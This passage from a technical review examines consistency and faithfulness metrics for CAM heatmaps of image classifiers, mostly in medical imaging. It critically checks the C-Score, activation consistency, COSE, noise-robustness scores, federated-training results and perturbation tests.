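Elangovan and Ting proposed the C-Score (Consistency Score) in *Quantifying Explanation Consistency* (April 2026). They argue that existing evaluations compare heatmaps with radiologists' marks but do not test whether a model uses the same spatial strategy for different patients with the same disease. The C-Score averages the soft IoU between heatmaps over pairs of correctly classified images from one class. It emphasises the intense parts of each heatmap and weights images by the classifier's confidence.

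A generic formula with these ingredients, which may differ in detail from the published one, is:

$$C=\frac{\sum_{a<b} w_a w_b\;\mathrm{sIoU}\big(H_a^{\gamma},H_b^{\gamma}\big)}{\sum_{a<b} w_a w_b}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ run over the correctly classified images of the class, and $w_a$ is the classifier's confidence in image $a$. Raising every cell to a power $\gamma$ greater than 1 shrinks weak values more than strong ones.

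Squaring the three example maps lowers the overlap of the first pair from 0.5 to 0.25, because their peaks lie in different cells. This lowers the mean from 0.17 to 0.08. If the classifier was 90% confident about the first two images and 60% confident about the third, the weights raise the mean to 0.11. Squaring also lowers the score of the two broad maps, but only from 0.89 to 0.78, so broad maps keep some of their advantage.

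Elangovan and Ting trained three convolutional networks, DenseNet201, InceptionV3 and ResNet50V2, on the Kermany collection of chest X-rays for thirty epochs, or passes through the training data. They started with transfer learning, which usually means training new final layers on top of a network that has already learned from photographs, and then moved to fine-tuning, which adjusts earlier layers as well.

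They calculated the C-Score with six CAM methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, MS Grad-CAM++, LayerCAM, EigenCAM and ScoreCAM. LayerCAM weights each cell by its own gradient instead of an average. EigenCAM and ScoreCAM don't use gradients. EigenCAM extracts the dominant pattern from the feature maps without using the class, while ScoreCAM weights each feature map by its measured effect on the class score.

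Elangovan and Ting describe three ways in which the C-Score sometimes diverged from the classifier's AUC. They call one of these "threshold-mediated gold list collapse", where the gold list is presumably the set of correctly classified images that enter the score. AUC depends only on how the classifier ranks patients, whereas a correct classification also depends on a cut-off. If healthy patients receive pneumonia probabilities of 0.6 to 0.7 and patients with pneumonia receive 0.8 to 0.9, the AUC is a perfect 1. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the classifier labels every healthy patient as having pneumonia, so the healthy class has no images left to compare.

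In another kind of divergence, "technique-specific attribution collapse at peak AUC", the maps of particular CAM methods collapsed while the classifier was performing at its best. If one method's maps collapse and another's do not, the collapse is weak evidence of a fault in the network. Elangovan and Ting similarly argue, in a separate comparison of CAM methods, that stability is a property of the model and the method together.

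An overall average can hide a class with inconsistent maps. Scores of 0.9 and 0.3 for two classes have the same average as two scores of 0.6. Pooling all the pairs can make this worse, because a class with three times as many images has about nine times as many pairs and would dominate the average. Reporting each class separately avoids both problems.

Elangovan and Ting also propose the C-Score as an early warning of unstable training. On ResNet50V2, ScoreCAM's consistency had detectably deteriorated one checkpoint (a saved copy of the network during training) before the AUC collapsed. This result is interesting, but it covers only one CAM method on one network. An alarm also needs a low rate of false alarms, and a method whose maps can collapse at peak AUC might raise many. A proper test would count how often a falling C-Score preceded a failure across many training runs, including ones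 that never fail.

The C-Score includes only correctly classified images, and this set changes between checkpoints as the network learns. The score can therefore rise or fall even if the heatmap of every image stays the same. Anyone using it as an alarm should also report how many images it includes.

### Several patterns within one class

An average over pairs cannot distinguish moderate agreement throughout a class from two separate patterns. Suppose the heat lies entirely on the left in 50 images and entirely on the right in 50 others, and the maps within each group are identical. The mean soft IoU is 0.49, almost the same as for a class in which every pair of maps has a soft IoU of about 0.5. The two patterns could mean that the classifier treats patients from two hospitals differently, or merely that the disease affects the left lung in half the patients and the right lung in the rest.

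*ConsensusXAI*, a medical imaging framework presented at a computer vision conference in 2026, uses clustering to find such patterns. Its Consensus Alignment Score measures how consistent the explanations are within a class. Its Latent Consensus step then looks for groups in a latent space, a compressed numerical description in which similar items lie close together. The groups show the dominant explanation patterns and can expose biases or inconsistencies that affect particular classes. The C-Score, by contrast, averages all the pairs in a class.

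The framework also produces a consensus heatmap for each class. In tests on four datasets from two types of medical imaging, the framework revealed class-level patterns better than IoU or structural similarity, according to its developers. This comparison depends on which patterns the researchers wanted to find, because there is no agreed true level of consistency to test against. The heatmap may be more useful than the score because it shows where the shared pattern lies. A radiologist who sees the pattern in the corner of the film will check what is there, which a score of 0.95 would give them no reason to do.

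### Activation consistency in Soft-CAM

Djoumessi and Berens (2025), in *Soft-CAM*, use "activation consistency" for a comparison between heatmaps and diagnoses. Soft-CAM modifies a convolutional network so that its final layer produces a map for each class, and the average of each map's cells is the class score. The cells can be positive or negative. Activation consistency is the share of positive cells in images of diseased patients, and the share of negative cells in images of healthy patients:

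$$AC_+=\frac{1}{N_{\text{disease}}}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{disease}}\frac{\#\{p: A_i(p)>0\}}{|A_i|}\qquad AC_-=\frac{1}{N_{\text{healthy}}}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{healthy}}\frac{\#\{p: A_i(p)<0\}}{|A_i|}$$

Here $A_i$ is the map for image $i$, $|A_i|$ is its number of cells, and # means "the number of". The formulas compare each map with the patient's label, not with other patients' maps, and they ignore location. If 30% of the cells are positive in every diseased image, $AC_+$ is 0.30 whether those cells are in the same place in every image or not.

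A higher $AC_+$ does not always mean a better map, although Djoumessi and Berens treat higher values as better. A sparse version of Soft-CAM adds a penalty during training that pushes weak cells towards zero. On retinal photographs, with ResNet-50 as the underlying network, the penalty raised $AC_+$ from 0.28 to 0.55. On OCT scans, which show the retina in cross-section, it lowered $AC_+$ to 0.23. Yet the sparse OCT maps were much better at finding lesions, and the share of the 15 hottest patches that overlapped clinicians' marks rose from 0.46 to 0.86.

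Djoumessi and Berens explain the lower value as a sign of more selective maps, which is reasonable, but then a high value cannot be the goal for small lesions. If a lesion covers 5% of an image, a map that highlights exactly that lesion has an $AC_+$ of 0.05, while a map that is positive everywhere scores 1. (The results for VGG-16 also need checking, because they show the same four averages for OCT scans and chest X-rays.)

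Activation consistency does not suit ordinary Grad-CAM because the ReLU removes every negative value, so $AC_-$ would always be 0. Djoumessi and Berens restricted the measure to Soft-CAM for a different reason, which is that heatmaps computed after training do not directly influence the decision.

### Altered copies of one image

Comparing an image with an altered copy avoids the problem of lesions that lie in different places. Lago and colleagues, for example, compare heatmaps at different X-ray doses and after rotating the image. They argue that explanations are hard to rely on if small, unimportant changes shift them a lot.

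Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, added the requirement that a heatmap change when the prediction changes. They altered images in ways that the networks had encountered in training. Some alterations changed only the appearance, such as the contrast, brightness or sharpness, and the heatmap was supposed to stay where it was. Others flipped, shifted or rotated the image, and the heatmap was supposed to move with it. For these, the researchers reversed the movement in the second heatmap before comparing the two, for example by flipping it back.

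They measured the similarity of two maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which combines their average values, their variation and the pattern they share. Identical maps score 1. For an image $x$ and an alteration $t$, the consistency score is:

$$\text{consistency}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{same prediction}}\mathrm{SSIM}\big(H(x),\;t^{-1}(H(t(x)))\big)$$

The symbol $t^{-1}$ means reversing a movement, and has no effect for changes of appearance. Sensitivity covers the cases where the prediction did change, either because of the alteration or because the second map, $H'$, came from an earlier checkpoint of the same network:

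$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{\text{different prediction}}\big(1-\mathrm{SSIM}(H,H')\big)$$

COSE is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$\mathrm{COSE}=\frac{2\cdot\text{consistency}\cdot\text{sensitivity}}{\text{consistency}+\text{sensitivity}}$$

COSE is the harmonic mean of consistency and sensitivity, so it is high only if both are high. With a consistency of 0.9, a sensitivity of 0.5 gives a COSE of 0.64, and a sensitivity of 0.1 gives 0.18.

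Daroya and colleagues tested seven heatmap methods on eight types of trained network and five datasets. Grad-CAM had the highest average COSE, at 64.66%, and led in 65% of the combinations of network and dataset. BlurIG, which adds up pixel gradients while gradually blurring the image, came second with 63.23%. Grad-CAM also had the highest average consistency. As training progressed and accuracy rose, Grad-CAM's maps generally became more like those of the finished network, so they responded to changes in the model.

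Grad-CAM was weak on sensitivity. On ResNet-50, its COSE was about 62% for four of the datasets but only 44.01% for the fifth, which contains photographs of 200 bird species. Daroya and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM highlights areas too large to reflect the small differences between species.

Another possible explanation is that when the prediction changes, the classifier's evidence changes too but stays in the same place. If a network told two species apart by the colour of the beak, for example, an accurate heatmap would stay on the beak when the prediction switched from one species to the other. The sensitivity formula would count this as a fault.

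Coherency, a related score, also compares two maps of one image, but uses the first heatmap to mask the image before computing the second.

### Robustness to noise

Sarkar, Bora and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Noise Robustness of Class Activation Maps*, also considered both how stable a map is and how it responds when the prediction changes. They divided each image into segments of similar-looking pixels, averaged the heat in each segment and ranked the segments from hottest to coldest. They then altered the image, for example with noise, blur or compression, and ranked the same segments again.

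They compared the rankings using rank-biased overlap (RBO), which gives the top places more weight. If $T_d$ and $T'_d$ are the $d$ hottest segments before and after the alteration:

$$\mathrm{RBO}=(1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{\infty}p^{\,d-1}\,\frac{|T_d\cap T'_d|}{d},\qquad p=0.9$$

In a very long list, swapping the two hottest segments lowers the score from 1 to 0.9, while swapping the tenth and eleventh lowers it by only about 0.004.

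Consistency is the median RBO among images whose predicted class stayed the same. For the second part, called responsiveness, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from the RBO alone whether the class had changed, and took its AUC. The final score is the product:

$$\text{robustness}=\text{consistency}\times\text{responsiveness}$$

The researchers applied six CAM methods to four networks, using 1,000 images from each of five datasets. Grad-CAM++ had the highest score for every network, dataset and type of alteration in the main comparison. With ResNet-50 and Gaussian noise added to ImageNet images, Grad-CAM++ scored 0.419, compared with 0.374 for Grad-CAM, 0.344 for HiResCAM and 0.215 for EigenCAM. Changing the segmentation algorithm hardly affected the scores.

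However, the product has a serious flaw, because a method that returns the same heatmap for every image would score 0.5, higher than the best score in the main comparison (0.481). Its segment ranking never changes, so its consistency is 1. Its RBO contains no information about the prediction, so its responsiveness is 0.5, the AUC of a guess. A harmonic mean would not fix this by itself, because an uninformative AUC would still be 0.5 instead of 0. Rescaling responsiveness so that guessing scores 0 would give the fixed heatmap a score of 0.

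EigenCAM comes closest to this imaginary method. Sarkar and colleagues found that its maps barely changed under noise, even when the prediction did. It had by far the highest score for weak Gaussian noise, 0.650, but its score dropped to 0.215 for medium noise. They explain that weak noise rarely changes the predicted class, so the score mostly reflects consistency, while stronger noise reveals that EigenCAM's maps don't respond to changes in the prediction.

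That explanation is hard to reconcile with the formula. Consistency cannot exceed 1, so a product of 0.650 requires a responsiveness of at least 0.65, which is well above chance for maps that supposedly do not respond. At medium noise, maps with a consistency near 1 would need a responsiveness of about 0.2, which is far below chance. Reporting consistency and responsiveness separately for each noise level would help resolve this.

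The results by noise level have other oddities. Each method's scores at the medium and high levels are identical for every type of alteration. The weakest motion blur uses a kernel one pixel wide, which would normally leave the image unchanged, so all the methods should score alike. Instead, Grad-CAM scores 0.384 and EigenCAM scores 0.640. These figures are therefore poor evidence of how heatmaps behave as noise increases, although testing for both stability and response is a sound idea.

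### When a consistent heatmap shows a consistent shortcut

The C-Score measures whether a model's heatmaps highlight the same place in different patients' images. Elangovan and Ting present it as a measure of whether the model reasons about those patients in the same way, but highlighting the same place is neither necessary nor sufficient for sound reasoning.

The X-ray classifier that relies on a hospital's corner label would get a C-Score close to 1 if its heatmaps were accurate and the label never moved. Scoring only correct, confident predictions does not fix this, because the classifier will often be correct and confident on images where the label predicts the disease. Confidence weights could even raise the score by giving the most weight to images where the label is clearest.

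Suppose another classifier correctly detects small lesions, which are equally likely to appear in any quarter of the image, and its heatmap covers exactly the quarter with the lesion. Two randomly chosen heatmaps match about a quarter of the time, so the mean soft IoU is about 0.25. A developer who chose the higher C-Score would pick the classifier that reads the label. Heatmaps that each covered a random quarter would also score about 0.25, so a low score cannot distinguish a sound classifier's heatmaps from meaningless ones.

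A heatmap that never changes, like the nearly identical blobs from the wafer classifier, gets a perfect score for consistency across images. The next table compares the scores in all three situations, assuming that the heatmaps of the corner label and the lesions are accurate.

| Score | Heat always on a corner label | Heat on lesions in varying places | Same heatmap for every image |
|---|---|---|---|
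| C-Score | High | Low | 1 |
| Activation consistency | $AC_+$ low if the label is small | $AC_+$ low if the lesions are small | $AC_+$ and $AC_-$ add up to at most 1 |
| COSE | Can be high | Can be high | Low |
| Noise robustness | Can be high | Can be high | About 0.5 |

COSE does not penalise the lesion detector for variation between patients, because it compares each heatmap only with other heatmaps of the same image. It also detects the fixed heatmap, which gets a sensitivity of 0 whenever a change of contrast or a different checkpoint changes the prediction. Flipping the image from left to right is another way to detect it. A fixed blob in the upper left of the heatmap stays there after the flip, so reversing the flip moves it to the upper right and the two maps no longer match.

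Activation consistency gives a rougher check. If 40% of the cells in a fixed map are positive, $AC_+$ is 0.4 and $AC_-$ can be at most 0.6, so a sum of the two above 1 rules out a fixed map. For the sparse Soft-CAM networks based on ResNet-50, the sums were 1.31 for retinal photographs, 1.24 for chest X-rays and 1.06 for OCT scans. The sums could be just as high if the maps responded to a shortcut.

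None of these scores shows whether a classifier is relying on the corner label. Flipping the X-ray moves the label to the opposite corner, and the heat moves with it. Reversing the flip on the new heatmap lines it up with the original, which raises consistency. If noise makes the label illegible, the prediction may change and the heat may move elsewhere, which raises sensitivity. An accurate heatmap of a shortcut therefore meets COSE's requirements, because COSE tests the heatmap method and not the quality of the classifier's evidence.

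Comparing heatmaps between classes would not reliably distinguish a fixed heatmap from a sound classifier's heatmaps either. A fixed heatmap overlaps as much between classes as within them, but a sound classifier's heatmaps might too if it relies on the lungs in images of both healthy and sick patients.

A more informative check uses a small sample of marked images to estimate how much the disease varies in position. If the marked regions of different patients have a mean IoU of 0.2 but their heatmaps have a mean soft IoU of 0.9, the heatmaps are probably not following the disease's position. The cause could be a shortcut, a fixed heatmap or very broad heat. An enlarged heart lies in roughly the same place in every patient, so high overlap would be normal and a low score would need explaining. The check can still miss a shortcut that moves with the disease, such as a drain that doctors insert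 near the affected part of the lung.

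## Does the score belong to the model, or to the way it was measured?

A consistency score depends on the CAM method, the layer, the threshold and the rule for comparing maps, as well as on the classifier. If another reasonable choice of these settings ranks a different classifier first, the score alone doesn't show which classifier has the more stable explanations.

### Two CAM methods, two winners

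Elangovan and Ting, who also proposed the C-Score, tested this in a position paper at ICML 2026. They trained DenseNet201, ResNet50V2 and InceptionV3 to sort chest X-rays into five classes: normal, pneumonia, tuberculosis, COVID-19 and lung opacity. They trained only the final layer for ten epochs, then fine-tuned the earlier layers too for another ten. By epoch 19, all three networks had an AUC above 0.99.

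They then compared each X-ray's heatmaps at epochs 8 and 19. A cell counted as highlighted if it exceeded 0.2 on the scaled map, and the main score was the IoU of the two highlighted areas. They used only the 2,430 of the 3,354 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both epochs, to keep corrected mistakes out of the comparison.

| CAM method | Network | IoU | Pattern correlation |
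|---|---|---|---|
| LayerCAM | InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.220 |
| LayerCAM | DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.368 |
| LayerCAM | ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.403 |
| Grad-CAM++ | DenseNet201 | 0.690 | 0.345 |
| Grad-CAM++ | InceptionV3 | 0.643 | 0.386 |
| Grad-CAM++ | ResNet50V2 | 0.383 | 0.506 |

The network with the most stable heatmaps, measured by IoU, was InceptionV3 with LayerCAM but DenseNet201 with Grad-CAM++, even though the networks, images and predictions were the same. Elangovan and Ting conclude that stability depends on the model and the method together, so testing one method isn't enough to claim that a model's explanations are stable in general. The comparison didn't include plain Grad-CAM, so the results don't show how the networks would rank with it.

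The averages exaggerate the reversal. Elangovan and Ting gave rare classes more weight, so tuberculosis, which makes up 4.2% of the test images, carries 52.8% of the weight in each average. InceptionV3's lead with LayerCAM comes entirely from that class, where its IoU was 0.775 and DenseNet201's was 0.617. Across the other four classes, with the same weights, DenseNet201 scores slightly higher. If every image counts equally, InceptionV3's lead shrinks from 0.078 to 0.019, which is negligible by the standard in the paper's appendix.

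Pneumonia is the only class where the top-scoring model changes with the saliency method. DenseNet201 leads on normal and COVID-19 images with both methods, and InceptionV3 leads on tuberculosis and lung opacity with both. The gap between models still depends heavily on the method. On COVID-19 images, InceptionV3's IoU was 0.720 with LayerCAM and only 0.404 with Grad-CAM++. The paper reports no repeated training runs, so a second run might also change the order.

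### The similarity measure changes the winner too

The last column of the table gives the cell-by-cell correlation between the two maps, which is high if the places that stand out in one map also stand out in the other. With both CAM methods, correlation ranks the three networks in the opposite order to IoU. InceptionV3 with LayerCAM has the highest IoU in the table and the lowest correlation. Elangovan and Ting describe ResNet50V2 as unstable with both methods, but it would have ranked first with both if they had chosen correlation as their main measure.

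Two pairs of four-cell maps show how this can happen:

| Earlier map | Later map | IoU above 0.2 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.4, 0.4, 0) | (0.4, 0.4, 1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| (1, 0.1, 0.1, 0) | (1, 0.3, 0.3, 0) | 0.33 | 0.97 |

In the top row the peak moves, but the same three cells stay above the threshold. In the bottom row the peak stays in place while the heat around it grows and crosses the threshold. ResNet50V2's maps may have changed in this second way, because with Grad-CAM++ their entropy, a measure of how widely the heat spreads, rose by 0.516 bits. (The paper calls this concentration, but its formula subtracts the later entropy from the earlier one, so the negative result means that the heat spread out.)

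IoU and correlation can disagree without either being wrong, because IoU measures whether the heat covers the same area and correlation measures whether the same places stand out. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) reports a similar disagreement between two other measures. Grad-CAM maps from two networks had high structural similarity (SSIM) because both consisted of concentrated blocks of heat, but the IoU of their 500 hottest pixels was modest.

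### Does it matter if the methods disagree?

One of the three objections Elangovan and Ting answer is that a single well-chosen method is enough. They reply that no agreed rule exists for matching methods to architectures, and that stability with one method does not carry over to another. This defeats general claims about stability, but not claims limited to one method. A hospital that only displays Grad-CAM maps, for example, mainly needs to know how stable those maps are. Elangovan and Ting accept claims about a named method, but they want regulators to make manufacturers specify the method and validate the device again if they change it. Otherwise a device could be cleared with one kind of heatmap and show doctors another.

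Another objection is that a shift in the heatmap does no harm while the predictions stay accurate. Elangovan and Ting reply that doctors and regulators expect trustworthy explanations, and that the maps changed even on images the networks classified correctly throughout. They take this as a sign of inconsistent reasoning. But fine-tuning is meant to change the network, including the layers that produce the feature maps. A shifted heatmap may accurately reflect a change in what the network uses, so a low IoU is not necessarily a fault.

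The third objection is that CAM methods measure different things, so people should expect them to disagree and can learn from the disagreement. Elangovan and Ting partly agree, and say this is why one method cannot support a general claim. They then recommend architectures whose stability scores barely depend on the method, such as DenseNet201 (0.699 and 0.690). This recommendation is weaker because LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ combine the same feature maps using the same network's gradients, so they could share an error. Similar stability scores also don't mean similar heatmaps, because each method could keep highlighting a different region throughout fine-tuning.

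They also propose a combined score that subtracts the variance between methods from the average stability. With equal weight on both terms, the published IoUs give about 0.71 for InceptionV3 and 0.69 for DenseNet201, so InceptionV3 still scores higher. The paper prints 0.675 for InceptionV3 and 0.736 for DenseNet201, which reverses the ranking, but these values do not follow from the formula. DenseNet201 would score higher only if the variance had more than about 3.5 times as much weight as the average.

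### Ten versions of one network

In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) tested whether heatmaps stay consistent when the training run or architecture changes. Their networks predicted how authentic people find AI-generated images, using 1,367 images and ratings from 25 people. They froze six networks already trained on other images and trained a small new output stage on top of each. They made ten versions of each architecture, with different random starting weights and different splits of the images into training and test sets.

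The table shows how well each architecture's predictions correlated with people's ratings and how closely the Grad-CAM maps from its ten versions agreed.

| Architecture | Correlation with ratings | Correlation between maps | IoU, hottest 5% | IoU, hottest 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| VGG16 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
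| VGG19 | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.41 | 0.58 |

The close agreement comes partly from the design. The frozen layers produced the same feature maps in every version, so only the weights that Grad-CAM gave those maps could differ. Re Depaolini and Hasson acknowledge that their result describes the stability of the output stage, not of the whole architecture. The three smile detectors that Bang and colleagues trained on balanced data differed far more in where their heatmaps peaked.

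Similar predictions did not guarantee similar maps. The versions of DenseNet161 agreed more closely in their predictions than those of VGG16 (0.90 against 0.84), but less closely in their heatmaps. Consistent maps were also not a reliable sign of accurate predictions, since the strongest correlation between Grad-CAM consistency and prediction error across images was only −0.14.

To compare architectures, the researchers averaged the ten maps for each image and correlated the averages. Re Depaolini and Hasson describe the agreement as low to moderate on average, and much lower than within an architecture, although it was strong for some images. They also made maps by covering small patches of the image and measuring the change in the prediction. The correlations between architectures for these maps were near zero, except for 0.35 between the two VGG networks. These maps are much less smooth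 than Grad-CAM's, which may explain part of the difference.

Some of the disagreement probably reflects real differences between the networks. People's ratings of authenticity and image quality correlated at 0.84, so a network could predict authenticity fairly well by judging quality. With the effect of quality statistically removed, the VGG networks' predictions had almost no correlation with authenticity (0.01 and 0.03), while the other four networks' predictions still correlated with it at 0.15 to 0.24. The VGG networks' Grad-CAM maps also differed most from the rest. This supports the view that disagreement between heatmaps can be informative, though a separate test was needed to show how the networks differed.

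### Why equal predictions allow different heatmaps

The Rashomon effect is the existence of many equally accurate models. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines a Rashomon set as all models whose error, or loss, is within a chosen tolerance of the best one found. Models in the set can use different features.

Suppose two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, always have the same value in the data, as they might if every dog in a photo collection wore a collar. Three classifiers could compute their scores as follows:

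$$f_A=x_1\qquad f_B=x_2\qquad f_C=\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1+x_2)$$

Three classifiers give identical answers on every available image, but $f_A$ relies only on the dog, $f_B$ only on the collar, and $f_C$ on both. Three different heatmaps could therefore all be accurate. The classifiers would also agree on more photos of the usual kind, but a photo of a dog without a collar would distinguish them.

*Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) shows this outside image classification. A formal check confirmed that several policies, which are rules for choosing actions, behaved identically in a given environment. But their saliency maps differed, and so did their behaviour once conditions changed.

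Grad-CAM maps can also differ between networks that rely on exactly the same features, because the method uses each network's internal feature maps. In the toy case from the first section, suppose the first feature map is higher by 2 in every cell and the next layer subtracts the 2 again. The network's output is unchanged for every possible image, but the heatmap is not:

$$0.5\begin{bmatrix}6&2\\2&2\end{bmatrix}-0.25\begin{bmatrix}0&2\\0&2\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}3&0.5\\1&0.5\end{bmatrix}\;\xrightarrow{\text{scale}}\;\begin{bmatrix}1&0\\0.2&0\end{bmatrix}$$

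The bottom-left cell changed from 0 to 0.2. Real networks are unlikely to differ so neatly, but different architectures have different feature maps, so some disagreement between their heatmaps may not reflect any difference in the features they rely on.

### Changing only the training procedure

Shahid and Mehboob (2026), in *Does Federated Training Degrade Explainability?*, kept the architecture and the CAM method fixed and changed how they trained a detector of fake face videos. In federated training, several organisations train copies of a network on their own data and send only the weights to a server, which averages them. Shahid and Mehboob simulated five organisations at four levels of similarity between their data, and compared the results with those of a network trained centrally on all the data.

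They computed a perturbation score and an IoU on 12,037 test images. For the perturbation score, they replaced the hottest 10% of pixels with the average colour, then the hottest 20%, and so on up to 100%, and averaged the drops in the probability of "fake". For IoU, they compared the hottest 20% of pixels in each federated network's map with the hottest 20% in the centralised network's map.

| Training | Accuracy | Perturbation score | IoU with centralised maps |
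|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | 97.31% | 0.0694 | – |
| Federated, similar data (1.0) | 96.68% | 0.1657 | 0.513 |
| Federated (0.5) | 95.31% | 0.1080 | 0.547 |
| Federated (0.3) | 94.43% | 0.0492 | 0.534 |
| Federated, very different data (0.1) | 78.42% | −0.0104 | 0.132 |

The top four networks differ in accuracy by at most three percentage points, but their perturbation scores range from 0.049 to 0.166. An IoU of 0.513 means that two networks' maps share about two thirds of their highlighted pixels. Two random selections of 20% of the pixels would have an IoU of about 0.11, so the last network's maps agree with the centralised ones barely more than they would by chance.

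Shahid and Mehboob suggest that averaging may steer a network towards features that work for every organisation, which would explain why two federated networks beat the centralised one. They say they have not established this. The study also lacks a second centralised network trained from a different random start, so an IoU of 0.513 could reflect federated training or just the usual difference between two runs. The same is true of the gaps in the perturbation score.

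They describe the negative score in the last row as a sign of misleading heatmaps, but −0.0104 is so close to zero that "uninformative" fits better. The network had largely failed. Five in six of the dataset's videos are fake, so if the test images kept that ratio, always answering "fake" would be right about 83% of the time.

Their conclusion that moderately different data do not reduce faithfulness is also too broad, because the network at 0.3 scored below the centralised one. They report a perfect rank correlation between data similarity and the change in the perturbation score, with a p-value below 0.001. But the correlation includes only four networks, and the probability that four values fall into any given order by chance is 1 in 24, or about 0.04.

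### A scorecard for medical devices

Lago and colleagues proposed a scorecard as a standard way to report such results in a 2025 preprint, which became a journal article in January 2026. The scorecard has a quantitative part and a descriptive part. The descriptive part names the explanation method and its software version, the intended users, the task and the model. It also describes known failures and how the developers validated the method.

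The quantitative part covers the criteria of consistency, plausibility, fidelity and usefulness. Usefulness means an explanation helps a clinician do a particular task better or faster. Measuring it requires a study with medical professionals, for example one where they work both with and without the explanation.

The researchers tried the first three criteria on a network that finds lesions in mammograms. They used 150 synthetic images, so they knew exactly where each lesion was. Half of the images had one lesion. They compared Eigen CAM with Ablation CAM, which switches off parts of the network and measures the effect on its output.

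Changing the X-ray dose or rotating the image made the heatmaps vary noticeably, even though the detector's accuracy stayed stable. Ablation CAM's maps matched the lesions much better than Eigen CAM's. Masking the hottest region on Ablation CAM's maps reduced the detector's accuracy, but doing the same with Eigen CAM's maps had little effect. The same detector would therefore score quite differently depending on which method produced the heatmaps.

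The scorecard sets no pass marks, and the researchers want developers to set and justify their own for each application. They also acknowledge that altering an image can reduce accuracy in ways unrelated to the model's reasoning. They state that the article does not represent FDA policy. Elangovan and Ting note that the article's consistency test uses one explanation method at a time, and suggest that it also account for variation between methods.

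### What to report with a score

Anyone reading a score needs to know at least seven things about it. The table fills them in for two results from this section.

| Choice | InceptionV3's IoU of 0.643 | The federated detector's IoU of 0.513 |
|---|---|---|
| CAM method | Grad-CAM++ | Grad-CAM |
| Layer | The last mixed block | The last convolutional layer |
| Target class | Presumably the correct one | "Fake", for every image |
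| Threshold | Cells above 0.2 on the scaled map | Hottest 20% of pixels |
| Similarity measure | IoU, before and after fine-tuning | IoU, centralised and federated |
| Images | 2,430 that three networks got right, with extra weight for rare classes | The test set |
| Spread over training runs | Not reported | Not reported |

Naming the CAM method tells readers little unless the layer is named too. According to *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025), many CAM methods become identical at the layer just before a network averages its feature maps, but differ at the last convolutional layer. If the averages feed straight into the class scores, every cell of a feature map has the same gradient there. Grad-CAM then gives the same map as HiResCAM, which uses each cell's own gradient instead of the average, so agreement between them would only show that they did the same calculation. In *CASE*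 (2025), switching layers within one DenseNet-201 made the results of a test for class-specific heatmaps less consistent.

The map shows the evidence for whichever class is chosen as the target. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* found that, on the silicon wafers, the heat from one network, DenseNet121, stayed in a single quadrant that depended on the class.

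Both thresholds in the table involve 20%, but the hottest 20% of pixels always cover a fifth of the image, while cells above 0.2 could cover almost all of it or very little. The size of the selected area affects the score. For DenseNet161 in the authenticity study, IoU rose from 0.41 for the hottest 5% of pixels to 0.58 for the hottest 25%. The overlap expected by chance would also rise, from about 0.03 to 0.14.

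Selecting images can create or remove an apparent advantage. *Clinically Informed Colour Encoding Improves the Localisation and Stability of Explanations* (2026) compares two classifiers of heart recordings, one using colour images and the other monochrome. The colour model's heatmaps seemed more faithful, but the model also detected far more of the at-risk heartbeats. On the 20 beats that both models classified correctly, the advantage in faithfulness disappeared, and reversed for three of the seven heatmap methods. The advantages in localisation and stability remained for six of the seven.

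Runs and checkpoints can affect the score even more. *endoExplain* (2026) applied a pointing test to colonoscopy images that the classifiers had scored highly. Across checkpoints, the failure rate ranged from 6.6% to 97.4% for Grad-CAM and from 0.0% to 21.6% for Eigen-CAM. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (2026) tested 90 models and found that architecture also affects perturbation scores.

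Elangovan and Ting report a score of 0.643 for InceptionV3, with a standard deviation of 0.172 across X-rays. This standard deviation doesn't show how much the score would change if they trained the network again. For a safety-critical use, the lowest similarity may matter more than the mean, and *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, lists this worst case as a measure of robustness.

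Retraining a model with different random seeds can also strengthen a result. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that individual heatmaps can vary with the seed, but its main correlations, calculated over whole datasets, stayed stable across the retrained networks.

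## Does hiding the highlighted region change the prediction?

A heatmap may highlight the lungs in an X-ray even if the classifier relies on a hospital's label in the corner of the image. A perturbation test can reveal this mismatch by altering the image and running the classifier again. If someone blanks out the lungs and the classifier still predicts pneumonia with the same confidence, the heatmap highlighted the wrong region.

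A heatmap that accurately highlights the corner label would pass this test, since covering the label changes the prediction. A person still has to decide whether the classifier should use what the map highlights.

### Showing the classifier only the highlighted part

*Grad-CAM++* (Chattopadhay, Sarkar and colleagues, 2017) compared its method with Grad-CAM by keeping the highlighted region and hiding the rest. This kind of test multiplies each pixel's value by the heat at that point, so a pixel with heat 1 stays the same, one with heat 0.5 keeps half its value, and one with heat 0 becomes 0. The classifier then receives the masked image.

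Average Drop is the average percentage of confidence that the classifier loses. For image $n$, let $y_n$ be its confidence in the class on the full image and $o_n$ its confidence on the masked one:

$$\text{Average Drop}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\;y_n-o_n)}{y_n}$$

Increase in Confidence is the percentage of images on which the masked version scores higher than the full one:

$$\text{Increase}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[o_n>y_n]$$

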